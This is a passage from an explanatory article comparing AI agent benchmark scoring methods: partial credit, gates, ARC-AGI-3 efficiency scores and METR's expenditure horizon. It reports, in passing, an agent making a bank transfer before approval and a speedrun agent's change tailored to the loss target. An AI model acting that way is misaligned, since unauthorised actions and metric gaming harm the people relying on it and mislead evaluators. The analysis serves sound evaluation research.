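| Multi-turn | Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 36.5% | 114 / 13 / 73 |

Sol ranks first on single-turn tasks and Opus on multi-turn tasks by both measures, but the rankings differ below first place. Gemini has a higher mean reward than Opus on single-turn tasks and than Sol on multi-turn tasks, but completes fewer tasks in each case.

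Near misses explain both reversals. On single-turn tasks, Gemini had 28 attempts that earned partial credit, averaging about 0.91, while Opus had only four. On an equipment-financing task, Gemini scored 0.93 in seven of eight attempts. Its only mistake each time was to overwrite a review note, which removed the statement that the supporting documents were already attached. That might not matter much to a bank whose staff read every file, and mean reward is probably the better guide there. But Opus is more useful to a bank that wants to hand over a few kinds of work completely, because it passed all eight attempts on six single-turn tasks, while Gemini did so on none.

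Neither reversal is statistically reliable. Rupawalla estimated the uncertainty by resampling the tasks, keeping each task's eight attempts together. The 95% interval for single-turn mean reward runs from 0.36 to 0.66 for Gemini and from 0.28 to 0.60 for Opus. Of the 24 comparisons (six pairs of models, two settings and two measures), only three showed differences that held up after correction for the number of comparisons, all on single-turn tasks. Sol beat Grok on both measures and beat Opus on mean reward. The 1,600 attempts cover only 25 tasks in each setting, and another 25 tasks could easily put the models in a different order.

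### Two judges, two leaders

GPT-6.1 Sol judged the criteria that a program couldn't check, and Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the same saved attempts independently. Both judges were also among the models being tested. They agreed on 96% to 97% of individual criteria but disagreed about which model led on multi-turn mean reward. Opus led Gemini by 0.538 to 0.510 with Sol as judge, but Gemini led Opus by 0.571 to 0.566 with Opus as judge. Opus had the highest full-pass rate with either judge. Opus lost the lead in mean reward when it was the judge, which is a little reassuring, but one case is weak evidence about whether models favour their own work.

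Gemini's mean reward rose by 0.061 when the judge changed, which adds up to about 12 full rewards over 200 attempts. Yet the judges disagreed about full passes in only about 11 of the 800 multi-turn attempts across all four models. Some of Gemini's gain, and probably most of it, must therefore have come from attempts that failed under both judges. This is possible because the reward can move from 0 to 0.9 when one judge fails a mandatory item and the other passes it, even if a smaller omission still prevents a full pass. On these tasks, the choice of judge affected the success rate less than the mean reward.

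Agreement between the judges also doesn't show that either was right, because both worked from the same shortened evidence. The grading software had cut the tool records in 780 of the 800 multi-turn files to fit a size limit.

### Why the measures diverge

The main reason is the multiplication described earlier. An agent with a 0.9 chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements meets all ten only 35% of the time. With a chance of 0.8 the full-pass rate is 11%, and with 0.99 it is 90%. An agent that gets steadily better at individual requirements can therefore seem to improve suddenly when judged by its full-pass rate.

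In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo used this effect to explain why larger language models seemed to gain some abilities suddenly. Many of the jumps came from tests that gave credit only for a perfect answer, such as a sum with every digit correct. With partial credit, the improvement looked smooth. The jump still matters, though, to someone who needs every digit to be correct.

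However, real requirements are far from independent. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated Mac desktop, including on 140 tasks that span several applications and average 4.1 checkpoints each. Using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, GPT-5.4 met 64.1% of the checkpoints and fully passed 48.6% of the tasks. If the checkpoints had been independent, it would have passed only about 16%. Failures cluster, presumably because an agent that can't find the right document fails every checkpoint that depends on it. Partial credit alone is therefore not enough to calculate a success rate.

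*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on command-line tasks that begin with office records that are half finished, out of date or wrong. On the tasks that involve repairing such records, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.3-Codex had the same partial credit, 0.676, but o3 fully passed 33.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex 13.0%. Overall, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 45.3%, with partial credit of 0.787. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest overall partial credit, 0.824, but ranked fourth on success rate, with 40.6%.

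For these repairs, the success rate seems a better guide than partial credit, which counts a half-finished repair as progress. In one task, the agent has to remove an outdated entry from a release plan and add the correct one, but agents often did only half of this. If an agent adds the correct entry but leaves the old one, a colleague finds two conflicting instructions, which may well be worse than finding the original mistake.

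Partial credit is more useful when agents pass very few tasks. Two versions of UI-TARS, a model trained to operate computers, each passed two of the 140 multi-application tasks in MacAgentBench (1.4%), but the larger version met 12.9% of the checkpoints and the smaller one 8.9%. A developer choosing which version to improve would want to know this, even though neither is useful to customers yet.

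Research tasks show similar gaps. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) wrote 82 tasks based on a research intern's work and tested 20 combinations of model and harness on them. Every combination passed a much larger share of individual checks than of whole tasks. The paper's text gives the gap as 21.7 to 35.9 percentage points, but its table includes one of 19.1. On the tasks they failed, agents passed between 52% and 66% of the checks on average.

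The ranking also depended on the measure here. Hermes Agent with Qwen-3.6-Plus passed more tasks than Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (61.4% to 52.4%) but slightly fewer checks (80.5% to 82.8%). Each agent attempted each task only once, so the nine-point difference in tasks passed could be luck.

Which problems the agents missed matters more than how many. In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated data, in which the results all end in identical digits. Most agents overlooked this and reported smaller flaws. Wang and colleagues report that Hermes Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 came close to meeting many of the scoring criteria but missed the fabrication. Such a review would be of little use to a journal editor, however many minor points it got right.

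### Easy checks and hard checks

Partial credit also depends on the mix of easy and hard checks. In the run where GPT-5.4 met 64.1% of MacAgentBench's checkpoints, it met 97.7% of those about file operations and 55.0% of those that required looking something up. If the designers had written more file checks, the same agent would have scored higher.

These benchmarks have no measure like METR's human completion times to put whole tasks on a common scale. Bank-World counts every task equally. Lai and colleagues group their tasks by the number of steps in a reference solution, but step count is a poor guide to difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 31% of the tasks with seven-step solutions and 70% of those with eight.

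### Combining the same checks in different ways

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice after deducting a refund, and the grader has five checks:

- The amount is correct (weight 0.40, critical).
- The payment has gone out (0.20, critical).
- The supplier has an email about the payment (0.15).
- The file has a note explaining the deduction (0.15).
- All other accounts are unchanged (0.10).

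MacAgentBench takes the plain average of its checks, and ClawForge takes a weighted average. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark set in a simulated software company, adds a bonus for finishing. An agent's score is half the fraction of points it earns, plus 0.5 if it completes everything.

Mind2Web 2, a test of long web searches, uses a gate. As Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, describe the rule, missing any critical check makes the score zero, and if the agent meets them all, the score is the average of the other checks. Gandhi and colleagues found this too harsh for their own PowerPoint tasks and replaced it with

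score = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N))

where C is the average of the critical checks and N the average of the others.

Run A does everything except write the note, run B does everything except make the payment, and run C does nothing at all.

| Rule | Run A: no note | Run B: no payment | Run C: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pass or zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Weighted average | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
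| Average with completion bonus | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gate, then average (Mind2Web 2) | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, then weighted average (Bank-World) | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical average less a penalty (PPT-Eval) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

A missing note lowers the plain average as much as a missing payment does, and the weights in this example hardly help. Run B is arguably worse than run C, because the supplier now has an email about a payment that was never made. Both gates at least give B the same score as doing nothing. PPT-Eval's rule gives B 0.50, which is much too high here.

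The objection to gates is stronger for slides. In one PowerPoint task, the agent had to add a fourth processor to a diagram. It drew the new circle but put it in the wrong place and left a related timing diagram unchanged. That attempt would score zero under Mind2Web 2's rule, though a person could move the circle in a few seconds and then update the other diagram. Unfinished slides rarely hurt anyone before their owner looks at them, so PPT-Eval's rule suits drafts like these. A gate suits work that takes effect before anyone can check it, such as a payment.

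Under Mind2Web 2's rule, once an agent meets the critical checks, only the minor ones count towards its score. An agent that paid the supplier correctly but failed all three minor checks would therefore get zero, the same as one that never started.

A completion bonus can also determine which model leads. TheAgentCompany's rule amounts to averaging partial credit and the success rate. Applied to ClawForge's overall results, it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.620 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.615. GPT-5.3-Codex would lead if the success rate got less than about 44% of the weight instead of half. The tasks provide no basis for choosing 50% over 40%, so a benchmark that uses such a bonus should publish partial credit and the success rate separately.

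Gates probably also explain why Bank-World's mean rewards are only 1 to 15 points above its full-pass rates, compared with 32 to 42 points in ClawForge, which has no gate. The tasks also differ, so the gates may not explain the whole difference.

### Credit for doing nothing

Run C gets credit under the averaging rules because it left the other accounts alone. The same thing happened in MacAgentBench. Two InternVL3.5 models could not produce commands in the format the OpenClaw harness requires, and their runs ended after one step. They passed no tasks but met 4.9% of the checkpoints, because some checkpoints give credit for leaving existing files untouched.

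An idle agent's score of 4.9% is close to the scores of the weakest agents that acted. The smaller InternVL3.5 model scored 5.4% on the same tasks when it controlled the screen directly, although its runs averaged about 32 steps across the whole benchmark. Subtracting 4.9 from the two UI-TARS scores leaves 8.0 and 4.0, so the larger version's score becomes twice the smaller version's instead of about one and a half times. The correction is rough, since an agent that acts can lose the points an idle one keeps, but it still seems better than treating 4.9% as progress.

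Designers can prevent the problem by letting such checks lower a score but not raise it. PPT-Eval applies this rule to minor checks when a task also has critical ones. Designers can also grade an idle agent before publishing anything. Rupawalla did this for all 50 tasks, and the mandatory requirements forced the reward to zero in 45. In the other five, the programmed checks alone would have allowed a maximum reward of between 0.67 and 0.90 if the judge had accepted everything else. The judge would probably have failed an agent that wrote no report, but Rupawalla didn't run it on those tasks.

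Knowing an idle agent's score would also help readers interpret the finding that failed research runs pass 52% to 66% of their checks. Those rates would be much less impressive if an agent that did nothing passed 40% than if it passed none.

### Does nine steps out of ten deserve 0.85?

Some people want an agent that completes nine of ten steps and then stops to score something like 0.85 instead of zero. *AgentWorld* similarly gives partial credit for near misses. Whether 0.85 is the right score depends on what it would take to finish the job.

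If a task has ten steps that each take a person ten minutes, someone who takes over from the agent after step nine needs ten minutes for the last step and perhaps five to see what the agent has done. The agent has saved 85 minutes out of 100, so 0.85 is the right score. This score also equals 1 minus normalised regret, with a finished job as the reference.

But small changes to the example change the score a lot. If the person doesn't trust the agent and spends five minutes checking each of the nine steps, the job takes 55 minutes and the score should be 0.45. If the last step takes 50 minutes and getting up to speed takes 20, the agent has saved half the time of a 140-minute job. And if nobody is there to finish a form before its deadline, the nine completed steps are worth nothing.

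A run can also look almost finished when it isn't. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, had a language model mark checklists from the logs of agents' runs. According to the logs, three failed runs at the same task met three, five and nine of its nine requirements. The benchmark's test had rejected the file that the third run saved, so Qin and colleagues added the failed test as a tenth item and gave the run 0.9. The score depends on the length of the checklist. Their checklists have 4 to 15 items, so a failed run with every original item ticked would get 0.80 on the shortest and 0.94 on the longest.

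Without the added item, these checklist scores were a weak guide to success. A run that passed the official test outscored one that failed only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Qin and colleagues also compared runs with and without written task instructions, known as skills. Among 879 pairs in which both runs passed or both failed, the skill raised the score by more than 0.10 in 20.9% and lowered it by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. Partial credit thus often differed even when the pass/fail result was the same, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, and some may be ordinary variation between runs.

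Finally, the missing step may come in the middle of the task. In one Bank-World attempt, Gemini had approval to transfer $43,650, found evidence that the correct amount was $51,800 and asked for approval of the larger sum. It then transferred the $51,800 about three minutes before the manager approved it. The customer received the right amount, so a regret score based only on the final balance would have been zero. Bank-World gave the attempt no credit because $8,150 of the transfer was unauthorised when the agent made it.

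## ARC-AGI-3: scoring how many actions an agent needs compared with people

A checklist measures how much of a task an agent finished, so an agent that tries every button until something works can get the same score as one that understands what it is doing. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It distinguishes between these agents by comparing the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game.

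### The games

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn the agent presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last action or selects a cell, and nothing changes between turns. Nobody tells the agent what the keys do or what counts as winning. The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the first level as an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

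ARC Prize has published 25 of the 135 games, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test models, and keeps the other 55 for a competition. The public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent built to play them.

### The formula

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency. Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the number of actions the agent took to finish it. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, are

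level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. ARC Prize sets h to the median number of actions among the people who finished the level, using the higher of the middle two counts if the number of people is even. Only actions that affect the game count, so the agent can reason for any length of time without penalty.

Each level's weight is its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1:

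game score = sum of (level number × level score) / sum of all level numbers

A game's score also can't exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight. An agent that finishes only the first four of five levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

The launch paper uses a slightly different formula that caps h / a at 1.15 before squaring. This allows a level score of 1.32, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. The difference affects how much a fast level can make up for a slow one. Suppose an agent gets the maximum score on the first four levels of a five-level game. It can still score 100% for the game if it takes about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level under the current rules, or 68% more under the paper's formula.

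### Two agents that finish the same levels

Suppose two agents play a five-level game and both get stuck on the last level.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent A's actions | A's level score | Agent B's actions | B's level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 40 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 160 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | not finished | 0 |
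| **Game score** | | | **52.3%** | | **10.4%** |

Agents A and B each finished 80% of the levels but not the whole game, so both have a success rate of zero. B used 2.6 times as many actions as A on those levels and scored a fifth as much.

An agent that finished only the first three levels, matching the human number of actions on each, would score 40%. That would beat both B and an agent that finished all five levels with twice the human number of actions, which would score 25%. Someone who needs the whole job done would rank the agent with 25% above the one with 40%.

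An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person loses 75 points on a level. It loses another 14 if it takes three times as many, and only 5 more if it takes four times as many. If the score were based on regret measured in wasted actions, each of those steps would lower the score by the same amount. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. A commenter, momom2, objects that there is no reason for the squaring and that it makes the score informative mainly near human level.

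To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. According to the launch paper, this has a negligible effect on scores because a level finished at that pace earns only 4%. But the levels are played in order, so an agent stopped on level 2 of a five-level game also loses its chance at levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight.

### The forerunner in robot navigation

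The launch paper credits the idea to a measure that Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018 for robots that have to find their way to a goal. Success weighted by path length is the average over all trials of

S × L / max(P, L)

where S is 1 if the robot reached the goal and 0 if it didn't, L is the length of the shortest path and P is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary scores 0.5.

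The shortest path is an oracle, so no robot can beat it and the measure can't go above 1. ARC Prize also estimates the fewest actions someone who already knows the rules would need to finish a game, but it doesn't use that number in the score. A first-time player has to use some actions to find out what the keys do, much as Lai and Robbins's player has to try each slot machine. The human baseline includes the actions people use to explore, so it is fairer to a learner, but an agent can beat it.

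### Which people set the baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Usually 10 to 15 people tried each public game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people solved all of it, and on that basis it states that humans can solve 100% of the games.

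The typical player did much worse than that. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, people solved the whole game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Some players could probably have solved more. Unsuccessful attempts in the full study lasted a median of 5.9 minutes out of the 20 allowed, so many players seem to have given up.

For five public games, ARC Prize lists how far all ten players got. Players solved the game in 56% of those 50 attempts and finished 71% of the levels. Applying ARC Prize's level weights lowers the 71% to 67%, which is the highest score those players could have averaged, however few actions they used. A score of 100% is therefore well above the average person's.

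The baseline also gets harder to match as a game goes on, because weaker players drop out. In the game sp80, at least ten of twelve players finished the first of six levels, but only two finished the last. That last level counts for 29% of the game's score, and its baseline is the number of actions taken by the slower of those two players. If one took 40 actions and the other 60, an agent that takes 60 scores 100% on the level. With the faster player as the baseline, it would score 44%.

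At launch, the baseline was the second-best player, and each level's score was capped at 100%. One level in one game depended on a lucky early choice, and people who easily beat the baseline on most levels could still score below 100% overall because of one poor level. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. It reports a net effect of half a percentage point for both people and AI, which was significant for models then scoring under 1%.

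The players' pay may also have made the baseline easier to beat. They earned a bonus for solving games, not for using fewer actions, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. An agent's score doesn't drop if it thinks before acting, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also points out.

### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now reports scores with two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

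| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on ARC Prize's results of 4 December. In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had reported 79% for Fable 5.2. On either figure, Fable scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness and lower with the adapter.

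The March scores reveal little about what weak agents did, because very different results can produce the same score. On six-level games, a model could score 0.5% by finishing only the first level of every game, using three times as many actions as a human. It could also score 0.5% by finishing the first level of one game in nine, using as many actions as a human, and no levels in the others. The model would complete about 17% of the levels in the first case and 2% in the second.

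GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% was misleading for a different reason. The Decoder reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that kept the reasoning and one that condensed older context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. It had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, so its low score was a poor guide to what it could do elsewhere.

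ARC Prize replied that a common setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. That is a reasonable aim, but the Standard harness seems to test note-keeping as much as puzzle-solving. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that scores across six levels of reasoning effort range from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The model could evidently work out nearly all the games at any effort level, provided it kept its earlier reasoning. The adapter score is more relevant to a customer who will use the provider's own settings.

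Harnesses built specifically for these games can make an even larger difference. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but on another game it scored 0% both ways. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and plan with it. They reached 99% partly because they used another model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better score, so the actions in the discarded run weren't counted.

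### Games solved beside the efficiency score

ARC Prize publishes few counts of games solved, but its report on GPT-6 Astra allows a rough estimate of the model's success rate. The model played 80 public and semi-private games at six effort settings, and it solved 167 of the 480 combinations with both the Standard harness and the adapter. Since it solved almost everything with the adapter, its success rate with the Standard harness was probably about 35%. Its six Standard scores on the semi-private games average 45%. The two figures don't cover quite the same games, but a higher score is expected because unfinished games still earn credit for their early levels.

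The Decoder reports that by July, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, models had solved six of the 25 public games. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), five of those were games that no model had beaten before Opus 5.

ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating AI from people even after models learned to finish the games. It now reports a nearly binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as a person or better. For such models, the score is close to a weighted share of levels completed. Counting actions still matters for programs that search blindly. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition tried as many actions as possible in the hope of winning by chance, and scored 12.6% and 6.7%.

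### What happens above human level

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Without the cap, an agent that needs half the human number of actions would score 400% on a level. With the cap, it gets 115%. A finished game can't score more than 100%, so an agent that needs half the human number of actions and one that needs a tenth both get 100%. Near the top, failing the last level of one six-level game out of 55 lowers the total by only about half a point.

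Researchers met the opposite problem with Atari video games, where scores had no cap. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tested a learning program on 49 games and compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. They used

human-normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

so that 0% meant no better than pressing buttons at random and 100% meant as good as the tester. The program scored about 2,500% on Video Pinball and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge. Where a person does only slightly better than random play, the denominator is small and the score can become enormous.

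A few such games can dominate an average. Suppose a program scores 0%, 10%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 90%, 150% and 2,500% on eight games. Its mean is 366%, although it does worse than the human on six of them. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed two alternatives. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, which gives 67.5% here. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target, usually human level, counting scores above the target as no shortfall, which gives 40%. If the 2,500% score doubled, the mean would rise to 679%, but the other two measures would not change.

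The optimality gap is a form of normalised regret, with the human as the reference policy and negative regret set to zero. Its name is misleading when the target is human level, since an agent can have a gap of zero without playing optimally. Subtracting an ARC-AGI-3 score from 100% gives the same kind of gap, apart from the small allowance above 100% on single levels. This gap is useful for finding where agents still fall short of people, but not for comparing agents that match or outperform them. ARC Prize could compare those agents by reporting their action counts relative to its estimate of the fewest possible, since they would still have room to improve on that measure.

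Action counts also don't reflect how much a run costs. GPT-6 Astra's run with the adapter at maximum effort cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

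## The NanoGPT speedrun: continuous scores compared at equal cost

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same collection of web text, and a run ends when the model's loss on text it was not trained on falls to 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word or piece of a word. A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to guessing among about 27 equally likely pieces. The first entry, in May 2024, took about 45 minutes. By April 2026, after 82 records, the time had fallen to under a minute and a half.

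The speedrun has no natural pass mark, and its scores are not capped at human level. Every improvement also costs money, in wages or computing, and ARC-AGI-3's action counts leave out that cost. In July 2026 METR used the contest to test a measure based on spending, called the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and people achieve equal improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

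### What a 1% improvement costs people

METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records. Together those records cut the training time by 9.8%, an average of about 14.5 hours of work per 1%. The rate varied widely between records. One took 5 hours and cut the time by 1.3%, or about 4 hours per 1%, while another took 16 hours and cut it by 0.3%, or about 53 hours per 1%.

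METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and related discussion. On the six records, these estimates agreed poorly with the contributors' estimates and were about 37% too low in total, so METR scaled up all the model's estimates. It settled on roughly 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The true cost could be much higher. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the average record in the interviews took. METR also left out the contributors' computing costs, but these were small, at about $3,000 for the same 18 records.

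### Six agent runs

METR started six models from record 78, which was set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to about $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 H100 chips for experiments. The harness prompted the models to keep going because they often declared the task finished after little effort.

Training times and losses vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many variants (GPT-5.5 produced around 650) and keeps the best one will appear to make progress even if none of them is better. If the random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best of 50 variants with no real effect will look about 0.7% faster on average, an improvement that would cost people about $1,700 to achieve.

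METR therefore reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, and both models had expenditure horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%.

These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost, as METR's own check makes clear.

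| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR considers the ranking roughly stable, but GPT-5.5 is ahead in the first row and behind in the other two. If people are two and a half times cheaper than METR assumed, Opus 4.8's horizon falls by a factor of 27. The $14,400 also exceeds the budget for a run, so METR presumably assumed that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more with the extra money.

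A run can be poor value overall even if the agent's horizon is $3,300. People would have produced Opus 4.8's 1.5% for about $3,750, far less than the $10,000 available to the agent. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its harness wasted a lot of them. A more economical harness probably wouldn't lengthen the horizons much, though, because the agents' progress had already slowed a lot by the time people caught up.

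The speedrun's maintainer then reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted those behind roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those changes, the gains were about 0.9% and 0.5%, or $2,250 and $1,250 of human work. One rejected change stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, a trick tailored to that target. The maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less helpful for training other models. By contrast, the best human ideas have spread beyond the contest. Developers elsewhere have widely adopted Muon, a training method that a contributor invented for the speedrun.

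The six models did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger models have come out since. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the contest. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, based mainly on its strong performance on the same speedrun task and on information from Anthropic. The July horizons are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do.

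### From two curves to one number

The expenditure horizon is one of several measures in a taxonomy by METR that starts from two curves. The first, s_A(x), is the score an agent reaches after spending x, and the second, s_H(x), is the score people reach with the same money. The inverse of the second curve, s_H⁻¹(s), is the amount people have to spend to reach a score s.

Suppose people paid $150 an hour gain 1% for every $2,000 in wages. Agent A's gain in percent is the square root of its spending in thousands of dollars, so it gains 1% for $1,000, 2% for $4,000 and 3% for $9,000. Agent B gains 1.2% with its first $200 and nothing after that.

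| Measure | Definition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed cost ($9,000) | s_A(x) | 3% | 1.2% |
| Cost at fixed score (1%) | smallest x that reaches the score | $1,000 | $200 |
| Continuous time horizon (agent spends $9,000) | s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)), converted to hours | 40 hours | 16 hours |
| Expenditure horizon | largest x at which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) | $4,000 | $2,400 |
| Cost saving | largest value of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x | $1,000 | $2,200 |

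Agent A achieves 3% with $9,000. People would need $6,000, or 40 hours' pay, to achieve the same, so the agent's continuous time horizon is 40 hours. Its expenditure horizon is $4,000, where the agent's curve, √x, crosses the human curve, x/2, with x in thousands of dollars. Its cost saving is the maximum of 2√x − x, which is $1,000. This occurs at x = 1, where the agent spends $1,000 on something that would cost people $2,000.

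Agent A has the longer expenditure horizon, but agent B saves more money. A company that can hire people to continue where the agent stops should prefer B, provided the agent's work doesn't make the remaining improvements harder to find. It would spend $200 on B, get the 1.2% improvement, and hire people to find the rest. Agent A is the better choice for a company that can't hire anyone and wants more than 1.2%.

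The cost saving is regret with its sign reversed. If people are the reference policy, agent A's regret is what it spent minus what people would have needed to spend for the same result. This regret is −$1,000 after A has spent $1,000, zero at $4,000, and $3,000 at $9,000. An agent that keeps spending beyond its expenditure horizon therefore does worse than people would have, even though its score is still rising.

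The taxonomy also includes the binary time horizon, which records only whether the agent matched a chosen human result. The standard time horizon, which Kinniment and colleagues report for current models, combines many of these passes and failures. On a pass/fail task, the cost of reaching a fixed score becomes the expected cost per success.

### When continuous measures help and when they fail

A pass mark can hide differences between agents' speedrun results. At 16 hours per 1%, people gain 0.5% in eight hours and 2.5% in forty. Developers commonly use both durations to set pass marks for research tasks. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would both pass the eight-hour mark, and all six agents would fail the forty-hour one. Neither mark separates a 1.5% gain from a 1% gain. METR calls the continuous time horizon much more statistically efficient than the binary one, which fits the earlier calculation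 of how much information a threshold discards. However, the continuous measure requires testers to know the whole human curve, rather than the single point needed for a pass mark.

The expenditure horizon can be meaningless when progress comes in a few large jumps. If people achieve nothing on a problem until they have spent $20,000, and then find a breakthrough worth 8%, an agent that gains 1% for $500 is ahead of them up to $20,000, so that is its expenditure horizon. An agent that gains 0.1% has the same horizon, and so does one that gains nothing, because it matches people's score of zero until the breakthrough. METR chose the speedrun partly because its progress since early 2025 has consisted of many small steps, none larger than 8%.

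The horizon is also unstable where the two curves are nearly parallel, because a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way. If the agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon is infinite, whether the agent does everything for half the human cost or for a hundredth of it. The ratio of human cost to agent cost at a fixed score still distinguishes these two cases, since it would be 2 in the first and 100 in the second. Agents are improving so fast that this ratio may soon be the more useful figure on problems like the speedrun.

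### Putting unlike problems on one scale

A saving in seconds and a fall in loss can't go into one average as they stand. METR met this difficulty in 2024 with RE-Bench, its seven machine-learning research problems. It gave each problem a starting solution and a strong reference solution, and rescaled the results between the two:

rescaled score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

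An agent that makes no progress scores 0, and one that matches the reference solution scores 1. Subtracting the score from 1 gives a normalised regret, with the reference solution as the reference policy.

The choice of scale affects an agent's score even on a single problem. Suppose the starting program takes 300 seconds and the reference solution takes 100. An agent that cuts the time to 200 seconds scores 0.50 on a linear scale, but 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the time counts equally.

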